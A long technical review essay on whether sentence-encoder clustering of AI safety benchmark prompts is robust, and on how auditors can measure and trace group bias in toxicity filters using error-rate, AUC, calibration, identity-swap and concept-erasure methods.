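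Clusters that sort prompts accurately by subject do not necessarily sort them by harm. A cluster of prompts about guns, for example, might mix requests for illegal weapons with ordinary questions about hunting. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, tested whether similarity to the average safe response could distinguish safe from unsafe responses. On BeaverTails prompts that had received both kinds of response, this measure ranked a safe response above an unsafe one 51–55% of the time, depending on the encoder, where guessing would give 50%. Using the difference between the average safe and unsafe embeddings instead raised this to 59–62%. The embeddings therefore contained some information about safety, but similarity to the average safe response captured little of it.

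Bennion and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of encoder limits what their analysis can represent, and they list the propagation of embedding bias as future work. Their paper illustrates how the problem could arise but does not measure its size.

### Do different encoders produce the same clusters?

A direct test would cluster the same prompts with several encoders and compare the results. The usual measure is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which counts how often two clusterings agree that a pair of items belongs together:

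ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that share a cluster in both clusterings. Each clustering's pair count is the number of pairs that share a cluster in it, and M is the average of the two counts. E is the value of S expected by chance, which is the product of the two counts divided by the total number of pairs. As *ISBC* (2026) explains, the index is 1 for identical clusterings and averages 0 for random ones with the same cluster sizes.

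For example, one encoder might sort six prompts into {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, and another into {A, B} and {C, D, E, F}. Six pairs of prompts share a cluster in the first clustering, seven in the second and four in both. There are 15 possible pairs, so E = 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 and M = 6.5. The ARI is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32, even though only prompt C has moved. In the four-prompt example, where one encoder groups by subject and the other by length, the ARI is −0.5, which is worse than chance.

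Comparing MiniLM with MPNet is a weak test because they often behave alike. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) used four encoders to merge chatbot answers with the same meaning, always with a similarity cut-off of 0.7. The share of questions for which the system found a matching reference answer differed by less than three percentage points between MPNet and a version of MiniLM. But with bge-large the system merged too many answers, and with e5-large it counted every question as a match. A researcher who tried only MPNet and MiniLM would have concluded that the encoder hardly mattered. Some of this difference comes from the fixed cut-off, which k-means does not use, and a separate cut-off for each encoder might have reduced it.

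*Map of Encoders* (Zhang and Bollegala, 2026) compared 1,101 sentence encoders by the similarities they assign among 10,000 sentences. Encoders with the same architecture tended to be close together, and those based on MPNet formed their own group. The comparison also predicted how well encoders would do on clustering tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.83 between predicted and actual performance. Testing several encoders from one family therefore adds less information than testing the same number from different families.

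*ISBC* gives more evidence that encoders disagree. It converts embeddings into binary codes and groups documents with the same code. The ARI between pairs of encoders was only 0.045 to 0.169. However, these groups were very small, and some held a single document. A slight difference between encoders can split such small groups, so encoders would probably agree more on six broad clusters.

The clustering method also affects how much the encoder matters. *Sentence-Level Topic Modeling with Lexical and Contextual Evidence* (2026) replaced MPNet with MiniLM in two topic models and compared their output with known categories. One model's ARI usually fell by at most 0.05, though it fell by 0.19 in one setting. The other scored only 0.02 to 0.12 on BBC news articles with MiniLM, and a model without embeddings beat it in every setting. So even switching between MiniLM and MPNet can change a study's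 findings.

Some conclusions hold when the encoder changes. *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* (2026) compared several ways of having a language model describe groups of research papers. The methods ranked in much the same order with MPNet as with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, although MPNet gave higher silhouette scores. Rankings may depend less on the encoder than absolute values do. For example, a study of benchmarks might find that WildGuardMix has the most self-harm prompts with most encoders, even if the exact percentage varied.

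A better set of encoders would vary in size, training and origin. *Scalable Parameter-Light Spectral Method for Clustering Short Text Embeddings* (2025) used such a set to separate the behaviour of its clustering method from the biases of the encoders. The set included a multilingual encoder with 560 million parameters and two versions of Qwen3-Embedding, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. Repeating the benchmark study with a similar set would show which of its findings depend on MiniLM.

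### Prompt length as a rival explanation

The median prompt is 55 to 136 characters long in Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and AILuminate, but more than 700 in GretelAI and WildGuardMix. Those last two benchmarks also have the most distinctive coverage in the study, so the clusters may partly reflect prompt length.

Length can't explain the whole result. It could separate GretelAI and WildGuardMix from the other three, but not from each other, and the study links them to different harms. Writing style might explain that difference. WildGuardMix includes jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules, and jailbreaks may resemble one another even when they request different harms. Bennion and colleagues discuss length as a possible confound and plot its distribution, but they do not adjust the clusters for it.

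The encoder's input limit could matter for the longest prompts. Kadadekar gives limits of 256 tokens for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and 384 for all-mpnet-base-v2, where a token is a word or word fragment. At four to five characters per token, a 700-character prompt has about 140 to 175 tokens, which fits within either limit. MiniLM would start cutting text at roughly 1,000 to 1,300 characters. Some prompts in the benchmark data have more than 2,500 characters, and MiniLM would cut about half of each. If a long role-play prompt ends with a harmful request, the embedding may reflect only the role-play.

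The input limit also depends on how the researcher loads the model. In *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, the Hugging Face user luciancap001 pointed out that the tokenizer, which splits the text, had begun to allow 512 tokens, while the model's description still gave 256. Bennion and colleagues name their encoder only as MiniLM and report no input limit, so a researcher who repeats the study could unknowingly embed different text.

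Length could also affect the clustering of prompts that fit within the limit. Liu and Shu detected length in less prominent directions of MPNet's embeddings, even though its average similarities barely changed with length, and clustering uses the whole embedding. They did not test MiniLM. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* found only weak correlations with length, but these do not rule out an effect, because hundreds of weak correlations can together reveal a good deal about length.

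*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues instead that embeddings of long texts resemble one another mainly because long texts cover several subjects, which the encoder blends into one vector. To separate this effect from length itself, the researchers compared texts that repeated one sentence with texts that joined different sentences. If they are right, a long prompt on one subject should cause few problems, but a jailbreak that moves between a story, a set of rules and a request could be embedded far from other prompts about the same harm.

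Liu and Shu's length-only placebo would be a useful check here. They used it to re-examine Liu's earlier finding that similarity among comments rose more for conservative Reddit users than for liberal ones after late 2022. They replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, which removed any link to the writer's politics or the date. The placebo still reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups. Answers on two technical Stack Exchange sites also seemed to become more alike after ChatGPT's release, but a placebo showed the same jump because the answers had become longer.

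For benchmarks, a researcher could create a placebo by replacing each prompt with a random one of similar length from the pooled collection, then recalculate each benchmark's share of every cluster. If the placebo version of WildGuardMix still fell mainly in the self-harm cluster, length would be enough to explain the finding. But most long prompts come from only two benchmarks, so many replacements would come from the same benchmark as the original. The placebo would then preserve some real differences in subject and overstate the effect of length.

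Comparing only prompts of similar length avoids that problem, but it would discard much of the data. A study could instead use regression to predict each number in the embedding from the prompt's length, subtract the prediction and cluster what remains. This keeps all the prompts but assumes that length has a simple effect, and Liu and Shu found effects that reversed direction as texts got longer. It could also remove real information. A privacy prompt may be long because it contains a customer record, so length would help distinguish that kind of harm. A finding that appeared with both methods would be much more credible.

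### Human categories and repeated runs

*Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, July 2026), a study of research on AI bias, went further with its checks. The researchers assigned 692 papers to five subject areas by hand, then embedded the abstracts with MPNet, MiniLM and SPECTER, an encoder for scientific papers. They tried 20 UMAP settings for each encoder and used a silhouette score to measure how well the resulting maps separated the five areas. MPNet scored 0.256, MiniLM 0.214 and SPECTER 0.205. The score was calculated using the human categories instead of the clusters, so an encoder scores higher when its maps match those categories more closely.

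They then clustered the MPNet map with HDBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and does not require the number of clusters to be set in advance. This produced four clusters, with a silhouette score of 0.685 and an ARI of 0.53 against the human categories. With UMAP's default settings, the same analysis produced only three clusters, and the ARI fell to 0.36.

| | Selected settings | Default settings |
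|---|---|---|
| Clusters found | 4 | 3 |
| ARI against human categories | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Health papers in their main cluster | 87.0% | 80.9% |
| Recommender-system papers in their main cluster | 85.5% | 85.5% |

Shrestha and colleagues' conclusion that their categories hold regardless of the UMAP settings is only partly true. With the default settings, each of four areas had at least 80% of its papers in a single cluster. There were only three clusters, so at least two of these areas must have shared one, although the paper treats them as separate.

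The ARI of 0.53 is not a fully independent test either. Shrestha and colleagues state that the clustering did not use the human categories, but they had used those categories to choose the encoder and the UMAP settings. It would be fairer to choose the settings using some of the papers and measure agreement on the rest. Shrestha and colleagues also clustered only the MPNet map, so their results do not show whether MiniLM or SPECTER would have produced the same clusters.

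The benchmark study could have made a similar comparison with little extra work, since Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and AILuminate have their own harm categories. A researcher could calculate the ARI between those categories and the clusters within each benchmark. A low value would show that the map divides harms into kinds differently than the benchmark's creators did. It would not prove the clusters wrong, because a benchmark's categories can be arbitrary too.

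Repeated runs would show how much of the result is due to chance. Bennion and colleagues used bootstrapping to calculate the margin of error around their silhouette score. They drew many new samples from the data, with some prompts repeated and others left out, and recalculated the score for each sample. Repeating the UMAP and k-means steps on every sample could also give a margin of error for each finding, such as WildGuardMix's share of the self-harm cluster. A stable silhouette score does not guarantee a stable share, because k-means can divide the map differently and still separate the clusters equally well.

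*Clozing the Gap* (2026), a study of reading times, uses a simpler version of this check. The researchers ran k-means five times on the same word embeddings and calculated the ARI between every pair of runs. Agreement was well above chance but fell as the number of clusters increased. A benchmark study could do the same with UMAP, whose layout also varies between runs. If two runs with MiniLM have an ARI of 0.6, an ARI of 0.6 between MiniLM and another encoder is no evidence that the encoder matters.

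Some disagreement between encoders may also come from forcing each prompt into one cluster. For example, a request for help with shooting members of a religious group involves both hate and weapons. Fuzzy clustering gives each prompt partial membership in several clusters, and in simulations by Dalmaijer and colleagues it detected overlapping groups better than k-means did. It could show whether encoders place a prompt in truly different groups or whether the prompt just fits two clusters.

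### Other uses of embeddings in benchmark research

Researchers also use embeddings to measure how much two datasets overlap. *ExpGuard* (2026) introduces a moderation dataset for specialised fields and compares it with three existing datasets, using all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to find the most similar existing prompt for each new prompt. The overlap was 5.1% with WildGuardMix, 5.7% with SALAD-Bench and 18.6% with BeaverTails.

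The higher figure for BeaverTails is reassuring because both datasets include prompts from the same source, so the method detected a known overlap. The absolute percentages are less reliable. They depend on a similarity cut-off, and the experiment with chatbot answers showed that the same cut-off can have very different effects with different encoders. MiniLM might also miss a duplicate reworded in technical language. Checking a sample of pairs just above and below the cut-off by hand would show how often the method counts different requests as duplicates or misses real ones.

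*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) uses the same encoder to check whether a benchmark's prompts are independent of one another. If 100 prompts are 20 questions each worded five ways, a model's score is less certain than it would be with 100 independent prompts. The paper measures clustering with the Hopkins statistic, which is around 0.5 for randomly scattered points and close to 1 for strongly clustered ones. Every benchmark scored above 0.6. Some of this clustering may come from the encoder, because embeddings of ordinary text are rarely spread evenly. The paper assumes that nearby embeddings reflect meaningful similarity, on the grounds that MiniLM's developers trained it for this purpose. A different encoder might give different clusters and so a different margin of error for the same model's score.

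Researchers can also compare benchmarks without an encoder, by using model scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) collected the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, models that do well on one should do well on the other. Comparing scores can give a different result from comparing prompts, since two benchmarks can contain similar prompts but score the answers differently. It would still be a useful test of an embedding map, because benchmarks that appear to cover the same harms should usually rank models in a similar order.

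*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks that researchers read and coded by hand. After the first 160, further batches of 10 to 15 revealed no new patterns. The researchers coded whole benchmarks rather than individual prompts, and human coders have their own biases. But another researcher can read their categories and dispute a particular decision, which is much harder to do with a prompt's position on a UMAP plot.

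## How can an auditor detect the propagation and find its source?

A safety filter is easier to check than a map of benchmark prompts, because people can label the same texts and count how often the filter disagrees with them. The auditor first checks whether the filter's errors affect some groups more than others. If they do, the auditor can replace the group's name with another group's in the same text to test whether the filter reacts to the name. The auditor can then change the labelled data and the encoder separately to see which change affects the gap in errors between groups.

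### Comparing error rates

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, proposed a simple measure after finding that toxicity classifiers gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". They calculated the error rates for texts containing each identity term t, then added up how far these rates were from the overall rates:

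false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

false negative equality difference = Σ |FNR − FNRₜ|

Suppose a test set has equal numbers of harmless texts about four groups, and the filter wrongly flags 4%, 5%, 5% and 10% of them. These rates differ from the overall false positive rate of 6% by 2, 1, 1 and 4 points, so the measure is 0.08. If all groups had the same rate, the measure would be 0.

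The total doesn't show which group the filter treats worst, or whether it flags that group too often or too rarely. It also depends on the threshold. Dixon and colleagues chose the threshold at which the false positive and false negative rates were equal, and a different threshold could reverse the ranking of two filters.

Small samples inflate the total too, because it adds absolute differences, so chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel out. If a filter has an underlying false positive rate of 5% for every group and is tested on 100 harmless texts for each of 50 identity terms, chance alone would produce a total of about 0.9. An auditor should therefore publish each group's rate, with its margin of error, next to any total.

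The choice of test texts also affects the result. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (2019) notes that comparing false positive rates leaves "significant wiggle room" in how researchers sample or generate the evaluation data. For example, HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs, which concern only some groups.

### Comparing scores instead of labels

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) avoids choosing a threshold by using AUC. For a safety filter, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The paper divides the test set into texts that mention a group and the rest, called the background, and calculates three versions of AUC.

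| Measure | Harmful texts from | Harmless texts from | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | The group | The group | The filter can't tell harmful from harmless texts about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | The background | The group | False positives for the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | The group | The background | False negatives for the group |

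Suppose a filter gives two harmful background texts scores of 0.6 and 0.8, and two harmless ones 0.1 and 0.2. It gives two harmful texts about the group 0.85 and 0.9, and two harmless ones 0.5 and 0.7. Subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC are both 1. But BPSN AUC is 0.75, because the harmless text about the group with 0.7 scores above the harmful background text with 0.6, which puts one of the four pairs in the wrong order. The filter ranks harmful texts about the group above harmless ones, but scores all of them too high.

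An early version of Perspective API had this problem. On artificial sentences containing "gay", Borkan and colleagues measured a subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of only 0.57. Google trained a later version with extra harmless examples, and BPSN AUC rose to 0.84.

AUC can miss a gap that matters at the threshold in use. Suppose harmless background texts score up to 0.3, harmless texts about a group score up to 0.55, and all harmful texts score at least 0.6. All three AUCs are then 1, but a filter with a threshold of 0.5 still wrongly flags some of the group's harmless texts. To detect such shifts, Borkan and colleagues added the average equality gap, which compares texts with the same label:

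average equality gap = ½ − P

The gap ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and a positive value means that the group's texts tend to score higher. In one simulation, a small upward shift in the group's scores left BPSN AUC at 0.99 but produced a gap of 0.42. None of these measures changed when a group's scores were more spread out around the same average, as long as the scores of harmful and harmless texts did not overlap.

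All of these measures also rely on the labels being correct, which Borkan and colleagues acknowledge is a significant assumption. If annotators wrongly labelled harmless posts in one dialect as toxic, a filter that repeated their mistakes would score perfectly. An auditor therefore needs to have some of the test texts relabelled, preferably by people who know the dialect.

### Calibration by group

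A filter's scores are calibrated if they match real frequencies, so that 80% of texts with a score of 0.8 are harmful. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. A common version sorts the texts into bins by score and calculates

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) |hₘ − pₘ|

where nₘ is the number of texts in bin m, N is the total number, hₘ is the share of the bin's texts that are harmful and pₘ is their average score.

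Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 160,000 online comments. The classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.013 overall and 0.010 for comments that mentioned no group, but for comments that mentioned one it ranged from 0.039 (women) to 0.144 (Jews). This matters if a platform automatically removes comments that score above 0.9 and sends less certain cases to moderators, because the same score carries a different risk of error depending on the group mentioned.

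BPSN AUC can't detect this problem, and a change that improves BPSN AUC can widen a gap in calibration error (ECE). When Surana gave more weight to rare groups in training, BPSN AUC for comments mentioning white people rose from 0.780 to 0.884, but the difference between the ECE for those comments and the ECE for the background grew from 0.077 to 0.232.

Small samples probably cause some of the calibration gap. If five texts in a bin all score 0.3, perfect calibration would require 1.5 of them to be harmful, so the bin shows an error of at least 0.1 however good the filter is. Surana's test set had only 83 comments mentioning Jews, spread over up to 15 bins. Surana calculated margins of error by resampling the comments, and most of the original estimates lie near the bottom of their intervals. For Black people, the gap is 0.085 and the interval runs from 0.077 to 0.180. This suggests that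 resampling inflates the measure further, so an interval that excludes zero is weaker evidence than usual. An auditor could generate artificial labels from the filter's own probabilities and recalculate ECE to estimate how much error to expect from chance.

A perfectly calibrated filter can still have different error rates for different groups. Suppose it gives every text a score of 0.6 or 0.1, meaning a 60% or 10% chance of being harmful, and flags those with 0.6. If 50 of 100 texts about one group score 0.6, 20 of those are harmless, as are 45 of the other 50. The filter therefore flags 20 of the 65 harmless texts, a false positive rate of 31%. If only 10 of 100 texts about another group score 0.6, it flags 4 of 85 harmless texts, or 5%. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* gives priority to false positive rates because calibration does not reflect what users experience.

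### How many texts an audit needs

Comparing two false positive rates, p₁ and p₂, takes about this many harmless texts per group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 allows at most a 5% chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. Telling 10% from 5% takes 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 harmless texts per group. Telling 7.5% from 5% takes almost 1,500, and telling 6% from 5% takes more than 8,000.

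Many published comparisons are smaller than that. Five of the eight groups in Surana's test set have between 83 and 276 comments, including the harmful ones. Only 83 of 20,000 randomly chosen comments mentioned Jews, so finding 430 harmless comments that mention them this way would require labelling more than 100,000. Borkan and colleagues reduced the number of comments people had to label by first using a model to select those that probably mentioned a group, but this can miss comments that refer to the group in unusual ways.

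An audit that covers many groups needs even more texts per group. Seven groups and two error rates make 14 comparisons, and if these were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 51%. Dividing the 5% limit by 14 reduces that chance to at most 5%, but raises the requirement from 430 texts per group to about 775.

### Testing whether the group's name is the cause

A gap in error rates may come from the content of the test texts rather than the filter's reaction to a group's name. An auditor can separate these causes with an identity swap, which changes only the group's name in a sentence. In Wang and Song's audit, the false positive gaps shrank once the sentences matched.

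The auditor should record changes in both the score and the label. With a frozen encoder and a linear head, the score before the logistic function changes by w · d. The average of this change over many sentences shows whether the filter shifts the scores of a group's texts in a consistent direction. The label changes show how often the shift is large enough to cross the filter's decision threshold.

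Swaps also need fewer texts, because each sentence is compared with its own altered copy. Suppose changing the name adds a wrong flag to 6% of harmless sentences and removes one from 1%. The gap is again five points, but about 220 pairs are enough to detect it with the same reliability.

Most swap tests use templates, as HateCheck does. Dixon and colleagues built 77,000 test sentences from templates such as "I am a … person, ask me anything" and "I hate all …". Templates are easy to produce and their labels are clear, but the results can depend heavily on the wording. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded templates from earlier research without changing their meaning, and measured bias fell by as much as 81% or rose by as much as 162%, depending on the task. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) reports results consistent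 with these from a wider set of models. An auditor therefore needs at least several wordings of each sentence, and can't put much weight on a conclusion that depends on one of them.

Some swaps change the correct label. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) gives the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", of which only the first is a common insult. Requiring the same score for both could harm the group that the insult targets. People should check that both versions deserve the same label before the auditor counts a difference in scores as an error.

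Comparing groups only with one another can also hide a bias that affects all of them. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), replacing one religion with another hardly changed Perspective API's average score, possibly because the classifier treated every mention of religion as similarly toxic. Counterfactuals written by a language model, which could change more of the sentence, seemed to be harder for the classifier. A simpler precaution is to include a version that mentions no group, such as "my neighbour" next to "my Muslim neighbour" and "my Christian neighbour".

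Templates may also make a filter look better than it is. Borkan and colleagues found more bias in real comments than in artificial ones, although the worst-affected groups were largely the same. Real writers often refer to groups indirectly, for example by mentioning same-sex marriage, and swapping group names in a template misses these references. It also misses bias against people who write in a dialect when the text names no group. An audit therefore needs templates to isolate the effect of a group's name and real posts to estimate how often the name causes errors.

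### Changing the data and the encoder separately

Identity swaps can show that a name changes the label, but the association could come from the encoder or from the labelled data. To test whether it comes from the data, the auditor keeps the encoder fixed, balances the training texts and retrains the head.

Dixon and colleagues ran an early experiment of this type, in which they trained the whole classifier. "Gay" appeared in 3% of their toxic training comments but 0.5% of comments overall. To balance such terms, they added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the 127,820 labelled comments. They balanced short and long texts separately, because toxic comments tended to be shorter and the classifier could have learned to use length as a clue.

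They also trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages. The false positive equality difference was 74.13 for the original model, 77.72 for the control and 52.94 for the balanced model. Additional text therefore did not help by itself, and the improvement came from the passages that mentioned the groups. (A single model tested on about 50 terms can't score above 50 or so, so these totals probably add up the ten training runs of each model.)

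Later work on Perspective is consistent with this. Borkan and colleagues found that results for short comments improved for most groups, but not for Black and Asian people. Google had not included the names of these groups in the extra training data.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) shows how much the data can matter when the encoder stays the same. In one experiment, it predicts sentiment using embeddings from DeepMoji, an older encoder for tweets. The gap between writers of two dialects was 0.136 when dialect and sentiment were unrelated in the data, and rose to 0.382 when the data linked each dialect to one sentiment in 80% of cases. Because the labels were for sentiment, the effect on a safety filter might be smaller or larger.

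To test the encoder, the auditor replaces it and keeps the texts and labels the same. The head has to be retrained, because two encoders arrange their numbers differently, but the type of head, the method for choosing its settings and the rule for setting its threshold should stay fixed. A filter that is stricter overall may have a larger gap for that reason alone, so it is best to set both thresholds to catch the same share of harmful texts. Tan and colleagues used much of this design to compare filters on Tamil text, though they compared languages instead of groups named in the text.

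Running both tests together gives four filters. The table shows invented gaps in false positive rates between two groups, in percentage points.

| | Original data | Balanced data | Effect of balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Encoder B | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Effect of changing the encoder | 4 | 5 | |

Switching from encoder A to B reduces the gap by 4 points with the original data and by 5 with the balanced data, an average of 4.5. Balancing the data reduces it by 5 points with encoder A and by 6 with encoder B, an average of 5.5. The two averages add up to the full 10-point improvement, from 12 to 2. A developer who could make only one change would gain slightly more from balancing the data.

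The 4.5 points measure only how much worse encoder A is than encoder B. If both encoders learned the same prejudice from similar web text, comparing them can't reveal it, and it may account for some of the last 2 points. Incomplete balancing or a flaw in the test set could also explain those 2 points.

The averages can mislead when either source alone is enough to cause the bias. Suppose the gap were 2 points with encoder B and balanced data, and 12 points in the other three cells. Both average effects would be 5 points, but changing just the encoder or just the data would leave the gap at 12. The toxicity experiment by Steed and colleagues came close to this pattern, since the bias disappeared only when they removed both the pretraining and the comments about the groups. An auditor who tests only one change could wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter.

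Comparing gaps also takes more data than comparing rates. With 430 harmless texts per group, a gap of 12 points has a margin of error of about 4 points in either direction. The auditor should therefore run all four filters on the same texts, which removes some of the noise. The auditor should also train each filter several times, because fairness can vary between runs of the same design.

A third experiment, like the one by Steed and colleagues, removes every training text that mentions one of the groups. If the gap remains, that suggests it comes from the encoder or the test set. The auditor should compare the resulting filter with one trained after removing the same number of randomly chosen texts, because a smaller training set can also change the gap.

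### Erasing the group from the embedding

Replacing an encoder changes thousands of things at once. Concept erasure is more precise, because it keeps the encoder and removes only information about the group. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict from the embedding which group a text belongs to. Its weight vector is u.
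2. Remove the direction that the classifier used, by changing each embedding z to z − (u · z) u / ‖u‖².
3. Train a new classifier on the changed embeddings and remove its direction too. Repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing.
4. Keep the encoder frozen and retrain the head on the cleaned embeddings.

Hard debiasing relies on a few word pairs chosen by hand, whereas INLP learns from data which directions to remove. Ravfogel and colleagues found that gender in word embeddings occupied dozens to hundreds of directions.

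*LEACE* (2023) describes a method that needs no repetition. If δ is the difference between the two groups' average embeddings, μ the average of all embeddings and Σ their covariance matrix (which records how the numbers vary together), the formula for two groups is

z′ = z − c δ, where c = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) / (δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

The number c estimates how far a text lies along the line between the two averages. Subtracting c δ gives both groups the same average with the smallest change possible for a linear formula. *LEACE* also includes a version that subtracts each group's average offset, which an auditor could use when the test set labels every text's group.

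Equal averages stop a linear classifier from doing better than guessing, at least on the data used to calculate them. A nonlinear classifier may still succeed. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Erasing linear information is therefore a weak test if the filter's head has hidden layers. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) describes general nonlinear erasure as an open problem and notes that existing methods often also remove useful information.

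There is a less obvious problem with erasing a group from the whole dataset. False positives occur only among harmless texts, and two groups can have the same overall average while their harmless texts still differ. Suppose 80% of the texts about group X are harmful but only 20% of those about group Y. After erasure, the embeddings might have these averages along the direction that the head uses for hostility:

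| | Harmful texts | Harmless texts | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Group Y | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The groups have the same average score overall, but harmless texts about group Y score 0.3 higher than those about group X. A filter trained on these embeddings could wrongly flag harmless texts about group Y more often, even though group X appeared more often in abusive texts.

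He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is general. A short calculation shows why. Suppose erasure worked within each label, so that harmful texts had the average score m₁ and harmless texts m₀ in both groups. If π₁ and π₂ are the shares of each group's texts that are harmful, the groups' overall averages would differ by

(π₁ − π₂)(m₁ − m₀)

A linear filter can give two groups equal average scores both overall and within each label only if the groups have the same share of harmful texts, or if the filter gives harmful and harmless texts the same average score and so no longer works.

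To audit false positives, an auditor can instead erase group information within each label. Ravfogel et al. recommended this in 2020, training the classifier in each round on texts from a single class. He et al. adapted LEACE in the same way. They tested their version on chest X-rays and celebrity photographs, so its effect on safety filters is unknown. After applying ordinary LEACE to the photographs, they could still detect the erased attribute within a label for all four encoders they tested.

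The dialect experiment also shows that erasure can reduce accuracy. In *Obliviator*, the strongest erasure reduced the gap in the most skewed data from 0.382 to 0.092, but sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%. Part of that loss was unavoidable. If dialect matches sentiment in 80% of cases, a classifier that gets sentiment right with probability a can guess dialect correctly with probability 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a), assuming that its errors don't depend on dialect. The researchers erased dialect until it could be predicted only 55% of the time, which limits a to at most 58%. When dialect and sentiment were unrelated, the same degree of erasure lowered accuracy by less than one point.

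If erasing information about the group from the embedding closes the gap, the filter was relying on that information. This doesn't prove the encoder was biased, because a head trained on skewed labels relies on the same information, and erasing it can close the gap in either case. Only the experiments with balanced or identity-free data can distinguish a biased encoder from skewed labels. If the gap remains, the filter may be using nonlinearly encoded group information or words associated with the group, or the test texts may differ in content. Erasing an equal number of random directions is a useful control, since removing anything from an embedding can change the errors.

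Erasure needs the same caution when it is used as a repair. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) states that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee", because information about a group can be entangled with information that the task requires.

### Why confidence doesn't reveal the failure

Monitoring a filter's confidence can miss a bias, though a platform may prefer it because labelled test texts are expensive. Confidence is the probability that the filter assigns to its own verdict, and a bias can make the filter more confident in a wrong answer than it was in the right one. For example, if a text scores −1, the filter gives it a 27% probability of being harmful and labels it harmless with 73% confidence. If the group's name raises the score to 2, the filter labels the text harmful with 88% confidence.

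Sahoo and colleagues found a much more general failure that confidence scores did not reveal. They trained logistic classifiers on frozen Qwen embeddings of online comments, then artificially changed the test embeddings to simulate an update of the language model. When the size of the change, σ, was 0.028, AUC had fallen from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and they report that the classifiers made 72% of their errors with more than 80% confidence.

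The exact share of errors that were confident is uncertain. The paper also reports an accuracy of 51.7% and states that 38.4% of all test comments were confident errors. Since 48.3% of comments were errors, about 80% of the errors were confident by this calculation. Either figure supports the warning about confidence. Noise can push a score far past the threshold to the wrong side, where the logistic function still gives a probability close to 0 or 1.

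The claim that tiny changes caused the collapse is much weaker. According to Sahoo and colleagues, σ = 0.02 corresponds to turning an embedding by about 1°. But their formula for random noise adds a separate error of that typical size to each of the embedding's 896 numbers. The embedding itself has length 1, and random noise in so many dimensions is almost at right angles to it, so

length of the noise ≈ 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

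angle ≈ arctan(0.60) ≈ 31°

The same quantity appears in the paper's appendix, which estimates the signal-to-noise ratio as 1 / (896 × 0.02²). The denominator, about 0.358, is the square of the noise's length, so the length is about 0.60. An error of 0.02 in each position is large because the numbers in a vector of length 1 with 896 positions have a typical size of only 0.033.

An angle of about 1° fits another type of change that Sahoo and colleagues tested, which moves every embedding by 0.02 in the same direction. This shift adds nearly the same amount to every score, so it should hardly affect the order of the texts or the AUC. But they report that every type of change they tested reduced AUC to about chance at the largest size, which their formulas don't explain.

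The appendix's explanation of the collapse has a similar problem. The signal-to-noise ratio is given as near 1 in one place and 2.79 in another, and classification is said to fail below about 3. But at 2.79, the noise for a text with a score of 1 would have a standard deviation of 0.6, which would change the text's label only about 5% of the time. The filter may have failed because the noise was larger than the differences between the comments' embeddings, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

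Sahoo and colleagues simulated the changes to embeddings instead of comparing two versions of a model, and they acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings differently. They also did not test whether the errors fell more heavily on any group. The experiment is therefore a good reason not to rely on confidence, but it doesn't show how often updates break filters or make them biased.

Surana's results bear more directly on group bias because the errors came from a real classifier. Withholding the 30% of verdicts with the lowest confidence reduced the overall error rate from 5.35% to 0.75%. For comments that mentioned white people, the error rate was 19.9 points above the background rate before this step and still 11.4 points above it afterwards. The wrongly flagged comments included criticism of racists. A platform that sent only uncertain cases to moderators would miss many of these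 errors.

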